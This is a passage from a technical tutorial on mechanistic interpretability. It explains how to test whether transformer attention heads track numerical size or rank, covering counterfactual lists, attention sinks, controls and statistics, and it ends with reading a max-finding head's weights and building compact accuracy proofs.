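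Singh attributes this to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Any part of an embedding that does not help with the comparison adds to the penalty, so training shrinks it until the embeddings lie close to a line. But the order weakened later in training, along with accuracy on the test pairs, and the 0.96 comes from the point where that accuracy was highest.

The order was less clear in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained language model. The correlation was about 0.81 for the digits 0 to 9, on the second component rather than the first, and 0.41 for the months. Singh attributes the weak result for months to the calendar being a cycle, which does not fit on a line. The correlation for months could also be due to chance. Twelve items in random order produce one at least that strong, in either direction, almost one time in five, and Singh examined the top three components, which makes a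 chance match more likely.

Singh calls the findings correlational and leaves interventions to future work. They concern embeddings and the residual stream, so they are not evidence that any head attends by rank. They do give a reason to be careful with heads that appear to. Suppose the embeddings lie exactly on a line, $x_j = c + r_j w$, where $r_j$ is the rank of item $j$ and $c$ and $w$ are fixed vectors. For a given query $q$, the attention score is then

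$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot W_K c}{\sqrt{d}} + r_j\,\frac{q \cdot W_K w}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

Only $r_j$ varies between items, so the scores rise or fall steadily with rank for almost any key matrix $W_K$, including a random one. An untrained head that reads these embeddings would therefore pass a rank-correlation test on every list. Randomising the whole model would hide this problem because it would also destroy the order in the embeddings. A stricter control keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers above them.

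*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies that control to place names in Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and they still accounted for 38% after passing through random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, but comparing them with guessing would have given them credit for much information that was already in the embeddings.

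In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) studied a one-layer attention model that outputs the largest number so far in a sequence, choosing from 1,000 possible numbers. A linear probe, which is a linear formula fitted to predict the number from its embedding, accounted for 98% of the variance. But the probe's direction was about 78 degrees away from the direction that mainly determines which number gets the most attention.

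They confirmed the role of that second direction by replacing only this part of a number's embedding with the corresponding part from a larger number. The replacement almost never made the model name that larger number, but at 40% of the relevant positions the model kept selecting the original number after a larger one should have displaced it. The probe's high accuracy alone would not have revealed this direction.

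A head can also help compare numbers even if its attention doesn't depend on their sizes. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found such a head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the task of naming the larger of two numbers. The head attends to the first number whatever its size and copies information about it to the position of the second, where MLP neurons compare the two. A search based on rank correlation would miss this head.

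### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights do not explain a model's output, because changing the weights in text classifiers often had little effect on the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this result does not fully rule out an explanatory role. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) summarises the exchange this way and examines the question in models that generate text.

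One experiment added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head. This raised the average weight on those tokens by 16–24%, but there was no clear sign that the extra attention helped predictions. There was no effect in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, a mixed effect in OPT-1.3B and some sign of harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B. The increase in weight was small in absolute terms, for example from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The change was also the same for all heads, so the experiment does not show whether one particular head's attention to a number matters.

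In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write short programs that predict a head's attention pattern from the text, and selected the best program for each head on held-out texts. They then replaced the head's attention pattern with the program's prediction. Doing this for a quarter of the heads increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. When they used programs of the wrong type, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads.

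Attention patterns can matter a great deal, but a close match between a pattern and its description does not show that the head matters. In TinyLlama-1.1B, replacing the best-matched heads with programs worked no better than setting their output to zero, until about a quarter of all heads had been replaced or zeroed. Hayes and colleagues conclude that many of these heads were attention sinks, which the model barely needed.

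### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a position, usually the first, that receives a large share of a head's attention regardless of which token is there. A head's attention weights sum to one, so it must always attend to something. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a common interpretation that a head attends mostly to the start token when its function requires nothing from the other tokens. The paper also cites a finding by Barbero and colleagues that almost 80% of attention in the largest Llama 3 model goes to the start token.

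Sinks also form without a special start token. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, 2026) removed the start token from ordinary English texts and counted the heads whose average weight on the first remaining token was above 0.3. They found 93% of heads in Llama-2-7B, 82% in Qwen2-7B and 73% in Pythia-1B, but only 3% in Mistral-7B. One cause they identify is that the first token can attend only to itself. When they forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself, the share of Llama-2-7B heads with a sink at that position rose from under 1% to 84%.

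No single cause explains attention sinks in every model. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2 to three interacting components, and notes that each component is absent from some models that still form sinks. Researchers therefore have to check for sinks in the model they are studying.

If a prompt begins with the list, the first number can become the attention sink. A head that always attends to the first of six numbers will attend to the largest in one out of six randomly ordered lists, on average. If the lists are in descending order, it will always attend to the largest, so it looks the same as a head that finds the largest number.

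A start token in front of the list draws the attention sink away from the numbers, but it can leave them with very little weight. Suppose a head gives the start token a weight of 0.97 and the numbers 3, 7 and 12 weights of 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015. The weights put the numbers in perfect order, but if a plot leaves out the start token and rescales the rest, the 12 appears to receive half of the head's attention instead of 1.5%.

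Sinks can also distort averages over many texts. Dangal and Shakya measured how attention falls with distance and found a spike at 100 tokens. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average weight there was more than three times the weight at a distance of 5. The spike appeared because their method of sampling positions made a distance of 100 coincide with the start of the text, and they excluded that distance from their analysis. To guard against similar distortions when testing a claimed sorting head, researchers can report the weight on the first token and put the largest number at every place in the list equally often.

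## Input lists that separate magnitude, rank, position and token identity

One attention pattern can fit several claims about a head. To choose between them, an investigator needs counterfactual lists rather than more lists of the same kind. A counterfactual list changes an input list in one chosen respect and holds the rest fixed, so that the rival claims predict different attention. This test only requires running the model on new inputs, so it can come before any intervention on the head.

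### An invented example

Suppose a prompt consists of a start token, the list 4, 9, 6 and a separator, and a head attends from the separator to the 9. It may be following the largest number, the middle position, the token "9" itself, or any number above some threshold. Because the head ignores the 6, the threshold would have to be at least 6 and below 9. Each explanation predicts where the head attends on other lists:

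| List | Largest number | Middle position | Token "9" | Above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9, 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 9, 4, 6 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 4, 7, 6 | 7 | 7 | none | 7 if the threshold is below 7, otherwise none |
| 4, 9, 12 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 and 12 equally |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 3 | none | none |

"None" means that no number stands out: the head would spread its weight evenly or put it on the start token.

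The list 9, 4, 12 would separate all four explanations, because they predict 12, 4, 9, and an even split between 9 and 12. But it differs from the original list in both order and content, so an unexpected result would be harder to trace to a cause.

Real heads give less tidy results. If a head's score is 0.5 times the token value, as in the earlier worked example, the largest number gets a weight of 0.77 in the list 4, 9, 6 but only 0.55 in 4, 7, 6 and 0.51 in 2, 3, 1. An investigator could mistake the drop for a partial preference for the token "9". Writing down the predicted weights before running the test helps avoid this mistake. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) recommends fixing the hypotheses, the measurement and the conditions for failure before collecting data.

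Three-number lists also fail to separate some competing explanations. The 9 in the middle is second from both the start and the end, and it is larger than the number just before it. In the list 12, 4, 9, 6, 5, these properties belong to different numbers: the largest is 12, the second from the start is 4, the second from the end is 6, and only 9 is larger than the number just before it.

### Size, rank and order

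An investigator can separate size from rank by changing the sizes while keeping the ranks. The lists 4, 9, 6 and 1, 3, 2 have the same ranks in the same places. A head that reads ranks computed by an earlier component gives both lists the same weights, while the head with scores of 0.5 times the token value gives the largest number a weight of 0.77 in the first list and 0.51 in the second. Adding 10 to every number would not work, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so that head would give 14, 19, 16 the same weights as 4, 9, 6.

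*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) presents an attention layer that could serve as a positive control here. The strictest version uses numbers only by comparing them, so its answers provably don't change when the numbers are replaced with others in the same relative order.

An investigator can test for position by keeping the same numbers and changing their order. The six orderings of 4, 9, 6 put the largest number in each position twice. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second of two numbers as the larger, whatever the numbers were. Their accuracy was about 50%, but it would have been close to 100% on a test set where the larger number always came second.

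Lists with repeated values show how much position affects the scores of a head that attends more to larger values. On the list 4, 9, 9, 6, a head without positional information gives both 9s the same attention weight. If the first 9 instead gets 0.6 and the second gets 0.2, their scores before the softmax differ by $\ln(0.6/0.2) = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$, which is the effect of position. If each unit of token value adds 0.5 to the score, a 9 in the earlier position would get more attention than an 11 in the later one, but less than a 12.

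### Gaps and list length

Random lists often have large gaps between values, which can hide errors on small gaps. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) tested a model on which of two three-digit numbers is larger. The model's accuracy was 0.97 when one number was half the other and 0.68 when they differed by a fifteenth. A head's hit rate should therefore be broken down by gap size, especially as trained sorting models can also fail on small gaps.

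Longer lists add competitors and usually also shrink the gap between the two largest values. If $n$ numbers are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the largest two is $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.059 for 16 numbers and 0.00024 for 4,096. The softmax networks that Mohsenvand trained to find the highest-priority item scored items with errors of a few thousandths of the priority range. These errors had no visible effect with 16 items but determined the outcome with thousands.

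Adding competitors can also limit how much weight any one item gets. Veličković and colleagues prove that if a head's highest and lowest scores differ by $\delta$, no item in a list of $n$ can get a weight above $e^{\delta}/n$. In Gemma 2B, the average $\delta$ across heads was 5.69 on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. With that spread, a head could give at most about 30% of its weight to any one number in a list of 1,000. It might still give the largest number the most weight, so a fixed cut-off such as 50% could wrongly reject it.

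Two sets of lists can separate these effects. One adds small numbers and keeps the top two fixed, as in 4, 9, 6, 1, 2, 3. The other keeps the length fixed and brings the top two closer together, as in 4, 9, 8.

### Numbers as text

In a toy model with one token per number, replacing the 9 with a 7 is enough to test for token identity. In a language model, the investigator can also replace "9" with "nine", which changes the token but keeps the size. If the head then stops attending to its target, the reason may be that the model failed to compare the two forms. The seven open-weight models that Yuchi and colleagues tested compared numbers in the same notation without error, but were only 50–70% accurate on questions such as whether $5.7 \times 10^2$ is larger than 580. The investigator therefore needs to check the model's answers on the new lists before examining its attention.

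Length in characters could also explain a head's apparent response to magnitude. In 4, 9, 12, the 12 is both the largest number and the only one with two digits. For a language model, 14, 19, 16 and 14, 19, 22 would be a better pair of lists because every number has two digits. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) attributes 8–15% of the variation in distances between number representations to digit count and 55–63% to the logarithm of size. It also uses controls matched for frequency, because how often a number appears in the training text can affect how well a model handles it.

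A number's spelling matters as well as its length. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) asked six models to judge how similar pairs of numbers were. Their judgements reflected both numerical distance and edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. For example, 199 and 200 are close in value but differ in every digit, while 199 and 999 are far apart in value but differ in only one digit. Lists that include both kinds of pair can distinguish a head that responds to value from one that responds to spelling.

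Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct splits numbers into digits, so it reads 42 as "4" and "2". Hindupur and colleagues studied how it compares numbers using 1,000 random pairs of two-digit numbers, each in both orders. They chose pairs with different leading digits so that the first output token would show which number the model had picked. In such pairs, the leading digit alone also determines which number is larger, so testing whether a head uses the whole number also requires lists such as 41, 47, 43, which share a leading digit.

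When a number is split into several tokens, the investigator must also decide which ones to count attention to. According to *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), a probe on the latest token of a long number could identify the token before it with 99% accuracy. Attention to the last token may therefore retrieve information about the whole number, so it makes sense to report the total weight on each number as well as the weight on each token.

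### An order taught in the prompt

A prompt can also teach an arbitrary order through solved examples, such as one in which 6 outranks 4 and 4 outranks 9. On the list 4, 9, 6, a head that follows numerical size still attends most to the 9, while a head that follows the taught order attends most to the 6. If the model still answers 9, it has not adopted the new order, so the test is inconclusive.

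*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) used a similar contrast for logical reasoning. The worked examples in its prompts followed one of two orders, and each altered example was as long as the original. Some heads responded to the demonstrated order, but the effect was weaker and less consistent across models and prompt templates than for heads that selected individual facts or rules.

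### Building matched pairs

Paired inputs should have the same wording and length and differ only in the property being tested. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) argues this for questions that a model should or should not answer. Earlier work took the two kinds of question from separate datasets, which can also differ in topic and style. The paper instead turns each question into a template and changes the phrase in one slot. A list test can do the same by filling the slot in "The numbers are 4, _, 6" with 9 or 7.

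The list an input is compared with determines what the comparison measures. Comparing 4, 9, 6 with 9, 4, 6 tests sensitivity to order, whereas 4, 7, 6 would test sensitivity to the middle number. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, therefore specifies which counterfactual to use with each input.

A later experiment that copies activations between the two inputs should do so in both directions, because the results can differ. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) tested both directions using questions with either their original answer labels or digits. Copying activations from a digit-labelled question into an originally labelled one changed the answer as predicted in 92–96% of pairs. Copying in the other direction did so in only 45–49%, although the model answered 95% of the digit-labelled questions correctly.

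Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed pairs to separate three explanations of how a model retrieves a fact from a list. The original input contains these facts, in order: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. It asks what Tim loves. In the counterfactual, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They then copied the activation at the last token from the counterfactual into the original:

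- If it carries a position, the model should take the second fact in the original and answer "jam".
- If it carries the name Ann, the model should answer "ale".
- If it carries a pointer to the word "pie", the model should find that word in the original and answer "pie".

None of these is "tea", the answer without the intervention. But "pie" was still ambiguous, because it was also the finished answer to the counterfactual question. They removed this ambiguity with counterfactuals whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the original. Copying a finished answer would still make the model output "cod", but copying a pointer would not, because the original contained no "cod" to retrieve. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the activation just before the retrieval step, but it did when they copied it one layer later. The earlier activation therefore carried a pointer.

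### Interpretations that changed with the dataset

The same study shows that results from short lists may not hold for longer ones. Earlier experiments with two or three facts had supported retrieval by position. With 20 facts, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position still controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle.

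An earlier study, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from novels suggested a third pattern. Across four datasets, the neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

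The annotators did not know which sets were top sentences and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and in only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But the patterns depended on the dataset, partly because each dataset covered a narrow, separate region of BERT's representations. A set of lists with numbers from 1 to 9 is similarly narrow.

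Number probes can also fail to transfer between notations. Yuchi and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number from Mistral-7B's activations. A probe fitted to ordinary decimals explained 56% of the variance on scientific notation, and one fitted to scientific notation explained 34% on decimals. A probe fitted to both explained over 99.8%. The probes fitted to one notation depended on features of that notation as well as on the number's size.

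A head's label can also be too specific. Searches for heads that handle particular relations return different heads for each relation, but *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) found a shared component that worked across many relations. In a list task, a head that seems specific to "largest" may also respond to "smallest" and "oldest".

A head sometimes works differently on different inputs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examined a head that copies a name to the end of a sentence. The head had the same broad role whichever of two names came first, but the signals involved pointed in partly opposite directions for the two orders. Testing only one order would have missed this difference.

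Different explanations can describe the same computation, however. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for the connections that five Pythia models use to copy a token from earlier in the text. They varied only how common the tokens were and obtained 75 sets of connections. The sets differed by token frequency, but connections found with rare tokens also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of performance. So if searches on small and large numbers return different heads, the investigator should test each set on both ranges before concluding that the model has two mechanisms.

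### Negative controls

A negative control is a test in which the claimed effect should be absent. One option is an unrelated task with the same tokens, such as "Buses 4, 9 and 6 stop here". If the head still attends to the 9, it may well follow size, but it does so whether or not the task requires the largest number.

Another control changes the task but keeps the answer the same. For example, 9 is both the largest of 4, 9, 6 and the median of 9, 12, 4. A head that attends to the 9 in both cases may be responding to the answer the model is about to give. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows why such controls matter. Copying one head's activation from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.21. The rise was 1.34 when both prompts required the same operation, so the effect,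 which had looked like a transfer of addition, was not specific to addition.

A baseline for the head under study should use randomly chosen heads from the same layers, tested on the same lists. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the heads they had identified, performance on logical reasoning fell sharply, while removing the same number of random heads had little effect. Removing the identified heads had a smaller but not negligible effect on a general-knowledge test, so these heads were important for reasoning but not exclusive to it.

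Shuffling the labels can expose a position bias. Suppose each list has three numbers, with the largest in the middle in 70% of lists and in each outer position in 15%. A head that always attends to the middle scores 70% at picking out the largest number. If the investigator randomly shuffles the recorded positions of the largest number among the lists, this head still scores 70%, so its original score is no evidence that it follows size. A head that always attends to the largest number would fall from 100% to about 54%.

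Shuffling labels can also test for differences between groups of heads. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) assigned 14 heads to one role in a reasoning task and 9 to another, and the two groups seemed to be at different depths in the model. To test this, it repeatedly shuffled the labels at random and counted how often the difference between the groups' median layers was at least as large as with the original labels.

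### How many lists

If a head attends to the predicted number on 180 of 200 lists, its hit rate is 90%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/200} \approx 0.021$. The 95% interval is about 4 points either way. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Quirke uses for some experiments, does not rely on this normal approximation and gives roughly 85% to 94%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many lists.

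The precision of each hit rate depends on the number of lists per contrast. If the 200 lists cover five contrasts equally, each contrast has only 40, and a 90% hit rate is uncertain by about 9 points. Even a perfect score on 40 lists doesn't show that a head never fails, because a head that fails 7% of the time would get all 40 right about once in 20 attempts.

The calculation also assumes independent lists. Hindupur and colleagues used 2,000 inputs, but a pair and its reversal contain the same two numbers, so it is safer to treat these inputs as 1,000 units. Lists used to select the head should not count towards its hit rate. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) separates these stages, using 192 prompts to find heads, 200 pairs for validation and 500 new prompts for the final evaluation. With 500 independent lists, a 90% hit rate is uncertain by about 2.6 percentage points.

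## Reading the weights of a head that finds the largest number

Counterfactual lists test a head on chosen inputs, but in a small enough model an investigator can read from the weights what the head does on every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for models that find the largest of four numbers. This is the best-established case of a largest-number head.

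### The models and their five tables

Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The input is four numbers from 0 to 63, each with its own token. The model outputs its prediction at the last position, so the last number is always the query token. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible lists. The models' mean accuracy over all possible lists was 0.9992.

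The logits come from the head, with its QK and OV circuits, and from the direct path, which takes the last number's embedding to the unembedding without passing through the head.

The next step separates token from position. Gross and colleagues average the four position embeddings and add the average to every token's embedding. Each position's difference from that average becomes a separate position part. This leaves five tables:

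- the token part of the QK circuit, with a score for each of the 64 query tokens and 64 attended tokens;
- the position part of the QK circuit, with a score for each query token and each of the four positions;
- the token part of the OV circuit, with the effect of each attended token on each of the 64 logits;
- the position part of the OV circuit, with the effect of each position on each logit;
- the direct path, with the effect of the last number on each logit.

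Together they have 12,800 entries, which determine the model's output on all 16.8 million lists.

### Singular value decomposition of the QK table

The token part of the QK circuit has 4,096 entries. Singular value decomposition (SVD) shows whether a simpler pattern underlies them. It writes any matrix $M$ as a sum of components,

$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each $u$ has one entry per row, each $v$ has one entry per column, and all have length 1. The $u$ vectors are mutually perpendicular, and so are the $v$ vectors. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ give the size of each component. Within a component, every row has the same profile $v$, scaled by that row's entry in $u$.

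The invented head's score is 0.5 times the token value, whatever the query token is, so for the numbers 3, 7 and 12, every row of its QK table is (1.5, 3.5, 6.0). One component reproduces the whole table, with $u = (0.58, 0.58, 0.58)$, $v = (0.21, 0.49, 0.84)$ and $\sigma = 12.3$. A next-larger head could not have such a table, because its row for 3 peaks at 7, its row for 7 peaks at 12, and neither row is a multiple of the other.

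In the trained models, the first singular value averages about 7,800 and the second about 13. Their ratio averages about 620, so a single component describes the table almost completely. Its 64 query-side entries are all close to 0.124, and they would each be $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$ if they were exactly equal. Its key-side entries rise steadily with the number. The head therefore gives higher attention scores to larger numbers, and does so to nearly the same extent for every query token.

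The rising key-side entries and flat query-side entries are the evidence that this head finds the largest number. The ratio alone would not be enough, because adding a large constant to every score also produces a dominant component without changing any attention weight.

### How strongly the head prefers larger numbers

After division by $\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{32}$, the score rises by an average of 1.236 for each unit of token value. Softmax turns this into a factor of $e^{1.236} \approx 3.44$, so each number gets about 3.44 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. On the list 60, 61, 62, 63, the weights are about 0.02, 0.06, 0.21 and 0.71. On a list with larger gaps, such as 3, 7, 12, the largest number gets over 99% of the attention.

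These weights use the average slope. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the slope is steeper for some query tokens than for others, so the head's exact weights vary with the last number.

### Copying, and the numbers the head does not copy

The OV table shows what the head does with the number it selects. If the head copies that number, the largest entry in each row should be on the diagonal, where the attended number and the output number are the same. This holds for all numbers above about 6 or 7, depending on the model. On average, off-diagonal entries are about 21.7 logits below the diagonal one.

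For the smallest numbers, the diagonal entry is not always the largest, so attending to a 2 may favour some other answer. This matters only when the list's maximum is that small. About 1 in 7,000 lists ($7^4 = 2{,}401$ in total) contain only numbers from 0 to 6. A training run would have included about 55 of them, so the model probably had little incentive to copy these numbers correctly. It is therefore more precise to claim that the head copies numbers above about 6, even though the exception barely affects accuracy.

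The position parts contribute almost nothing. The entries in the QK position table average 0.31 after scaling, about a quarter of the effect of one unit of token value. When Gross and colleagues set this table to zero, mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The entries in the OV position table are also negligible.

The direct path has entries of about 2.5 logits, which is small compared with 21.7. It gives slightly higher logits to larger numbers in general and to the last number in particular. It cannot find the maximum by itself, because it carries no information about the other three numbers. The head is therefore necessary, and no other head could be performing the same function.

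### The margin against repeated rivals

Several copies of a slightly smaller number can outweigh the maximum, as two 11s outweigh a 12 when the score is 0.5 times the token value. If the maximum's score exceeds its rival's by $\Delta$ and the rival occurs $n$ times, the maximum gets a weight of

$$a_{\max} = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n}.$$

This exceeds one half only if $\Delta > \log n$, the condition that Gatmiry and colleagues derived. More generally, the maximum gets at least a share $p$ of the attention if $\Delta \ge \log n + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The lead needed for a 90% share is therefore about 2.2 larger than the lead needed for a 50% share.

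A list of four has at most three copies of the rival, so the maximum's score must lead by more than $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ to outweigh them. The learned slope of 1.236 is just enough when the two numbers differ by one. On the list 62, 62, 62, 63, the maximum gets $3.44/(3.44+3)$, or about 53% of the attention. With a fourth 62 it would get only 46%. At the same slope, a number two above its rival outweighs up to 11 copies, and a number three above outweighs up to 40.

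Even with 53% of the attention, the maximum has only a narrow lead in the output. If the head copies both numbers with the average strength of 21.7 logits, the correct answer leads by $(0.534 - 0.466) \times 21.7$, or about 1.5 logits. The direct path has entries of that size and could change the answer. Tests on random lists would rarely reveal the problem, because only 252 of the 16.8 million lists contain a maximum and three copies of the number just below it.

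### Why attention spreads out on longer lists

The required lead grows with the length of the list, but a trained head's slope is fixed, so accuracy falls as the list gets longer. Veličković and colleagues' single-head network, trained on sets of up to 16 items, was 98.6% accurate with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384.

The cause is that no item's weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores and $n$ is the number of items. This limit holds because the largest softmax term is $e^{\delta}$ times the smallest, and the denominator is the sum of $n$ terms at least as large as the smallest. If $\delta$ stays bounded as the list grows, the limit shrinks towards zero. Veličković and colleagues prove that $\delta$ is bounded in any transformer with a finite vocabulary. Its layers are continuous functions, and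 an average of vectors always lies within the region they enclose, so the scores stay in a fixed range however long the input is.

For the heads that Gross and colleagues studied, this limit doesn't matter in practice. Their scores span about $63 \times 1.236 \approx 78$, so the list would need more than $10^{33}$ items before the limit fell below 1. The limit also applies only to the attention a single token can get, and copies of the maximum can share attention without harm. If every number from 0 to 63 were equally common in a very long list, the 63s together would still get about 71% of the attention at the average slope. Such a head fails when the list contains too many numbers close to the maximum.

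Hayase and Karakida (2026) generalize this in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*. They count how many competitors lie within each distance of the highest score, and prove that this count determines how much a model must sharpen its scores to keep attention concentrated. Earlier analyses proposed scaling the scores by factors ranging from $\sqrt{\log n}$ to $(\log n)^2$, and the framework attributes the differences to different distributions of competitors. For one common case, where a single relevant token competes with randomly scored irrelevant ones, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives that the relevant token's lead must grow as $\log n$.

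Some models modify softmax to counter the spread. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) examines a method that multiplies the scores by a constant times $\log n$, so every lead grows with the length of the input. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) instead replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant items a weight of exactly zero. An investigator needs to know which function a model uses before converting a slope into attention weights.

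Sharpening alone has limited benefit because it cannot change which item has the highest score. Veličković and colleagues adjusted the sharpness according to the spread of each attention pattern, without retraining. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384.

### Turning the interpretation into a proof

Gross and colleagues used their interpretation to prove lower limits on each model's accuracy. Each proof combines a calculation on the weights with a mathematical argument that the result never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A wrong interpretation therefore gives a low guarantee, but not a false one. (The argument assumes exact arithmetic and leaves the computer's rounding errors to future work.)

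The simplest proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million lists. This establishes the exact accuracy, 0.9992 on average, but it requires no understanding of how the model works and becomes infeasible for longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, it would take about $2^{148}$ operations.

The cubic proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, checks far fewer lists. For example, in the list 12, 7, 40, 25, the maximum is 40 and the query token is 25. If the model answers correctly on both 12, 12, 40, 25 and 7, 7, 40, 25, it must also be correct on the original list.

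The reason is easiest to see without the position parts. For any wrong answer $w$, the model prefers 40 to $w$ if

$$\sum_i e^{s_i}\,(h_i + D) < 0 .$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of the $i$th number, $h_i$ is how much attending to it favours $w$ over 40, and $D$ is how much the direct path favours $w$ over 40. Multiplying by the softmax denominator has turned the weighted average into a sum. With the query token fixed, each number's term in the sum doesn't depend on the other numbers. The sum for 12, 7, 40, 25 is therefore the average of the sums for the other two lists, so it is negative if both of those are.

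The proof therefore only needs to check lists with a maximum, a query token and copies of at most one other number. It assumes the least favourable arrangement of positions. On average, it guarantees an accuracy of 0.953 with about one four-millionth of the computation needed to check every list. For separate models trained on lists of 20, a proof of this kind guaranteed an accuracy of 0.884 in under two minutes.

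The sub-cubic proofs save more computation by using the head's attention pattern. Attention rises with the number and hardly depends on the query, so the proof can group all numbers far enough below the maximum and assume that each has the worst OV effect found in the group. It counts the model's answer as wrong for any list in which the largest number below the maximum is too close to the maximum.

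| Proof | What it relies on | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 0.999 | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | The split into circuits, and the small effect of position | 0.953 | $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention rises with the number | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified QK | Also that a few SVD components describe the QK table | 0.675 | $2^{22}$ |
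| Quadratic QK | The same, without multiplying out the QK matrices | 0.316 | $2^{21}$ |

At this vocabulary size, the last two proofs take at least as much computation as the ordinary sub-cubic one, but the computation they need to check the QK circuit grows more slowly with model size.

### What the lost accuracy reveals

The models' accuracy is the same whichever proof is used. The guaranteed accuracy drops from 0.999 under brute force to 0.702 under the sub-cubic proof because the explanation used in the sub-cubic proof is too coarse to settle some lists. Much of the loss comes from failing to separate close numbers. The runner-up is at least six below the maximum in 72% of all lists, so settling only those lists would give a guarantee of about 0.70.

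Simplifying the QK table lowers the guarantee only from 0.702 to 0.675. This is good evidence that the head attends by size, since the proof discards nearly everything else in that table. But the proof does not depend on the scores rising linearly, so the guarantee is not evidence that they do.

The OV circuit is less well understood. Gross and colleagues found no way to check the copying without computing the whole 64-by-64 table. The residual stream has only 32 dimensions, so the model cannot give each of the 64 numbers its own perpendicular direction. The description "the head copies" is correct for most of the table, but it does not explain how the matrices produce the table with so few dimensions.

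A looser guarantee does not always mean a worse explanation. Across the 102 kinds of proof that Gross and colleagues tried, those that used more understanding gave lower guarantees because they also compressed the model more. A fair comparison therefore uses the same kind of proof. For one kind of sub-cubic proof, guarantees were higher in models whose QK table was closer to a single component, and the ratio of the table's first two singular values accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly measures an explanation's accuracy by the tightness of the guarantee and its simplicity by the shortness of the proof.

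### Why unexplained errors compound

The quadratic proof guarantees only 0.316 because the explanation does not cover some small residual terms. The QK table is the product of the query-side embedding, the query matrix, the key matrix and the key-side embedding. Gross and colleagues removed the leading SVD components from each of these matrices and asked how much the remaining noise could change the scores within a row. In the model they examined most closely, the largest difference was 1.85. One unit of token value corresponds to about 7 on this scale, before division by $\sqrt{32}$, so the noise amounts to about a quarter of a unit.

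Computing that figure exactly requires multiplying out the matrices, which is what a short proof must avoid. The cheaper methods overestimate the noise, some of them enormously:

| Method | Limit on the difference | In units of token value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Best limit without multiplying all four matrices | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
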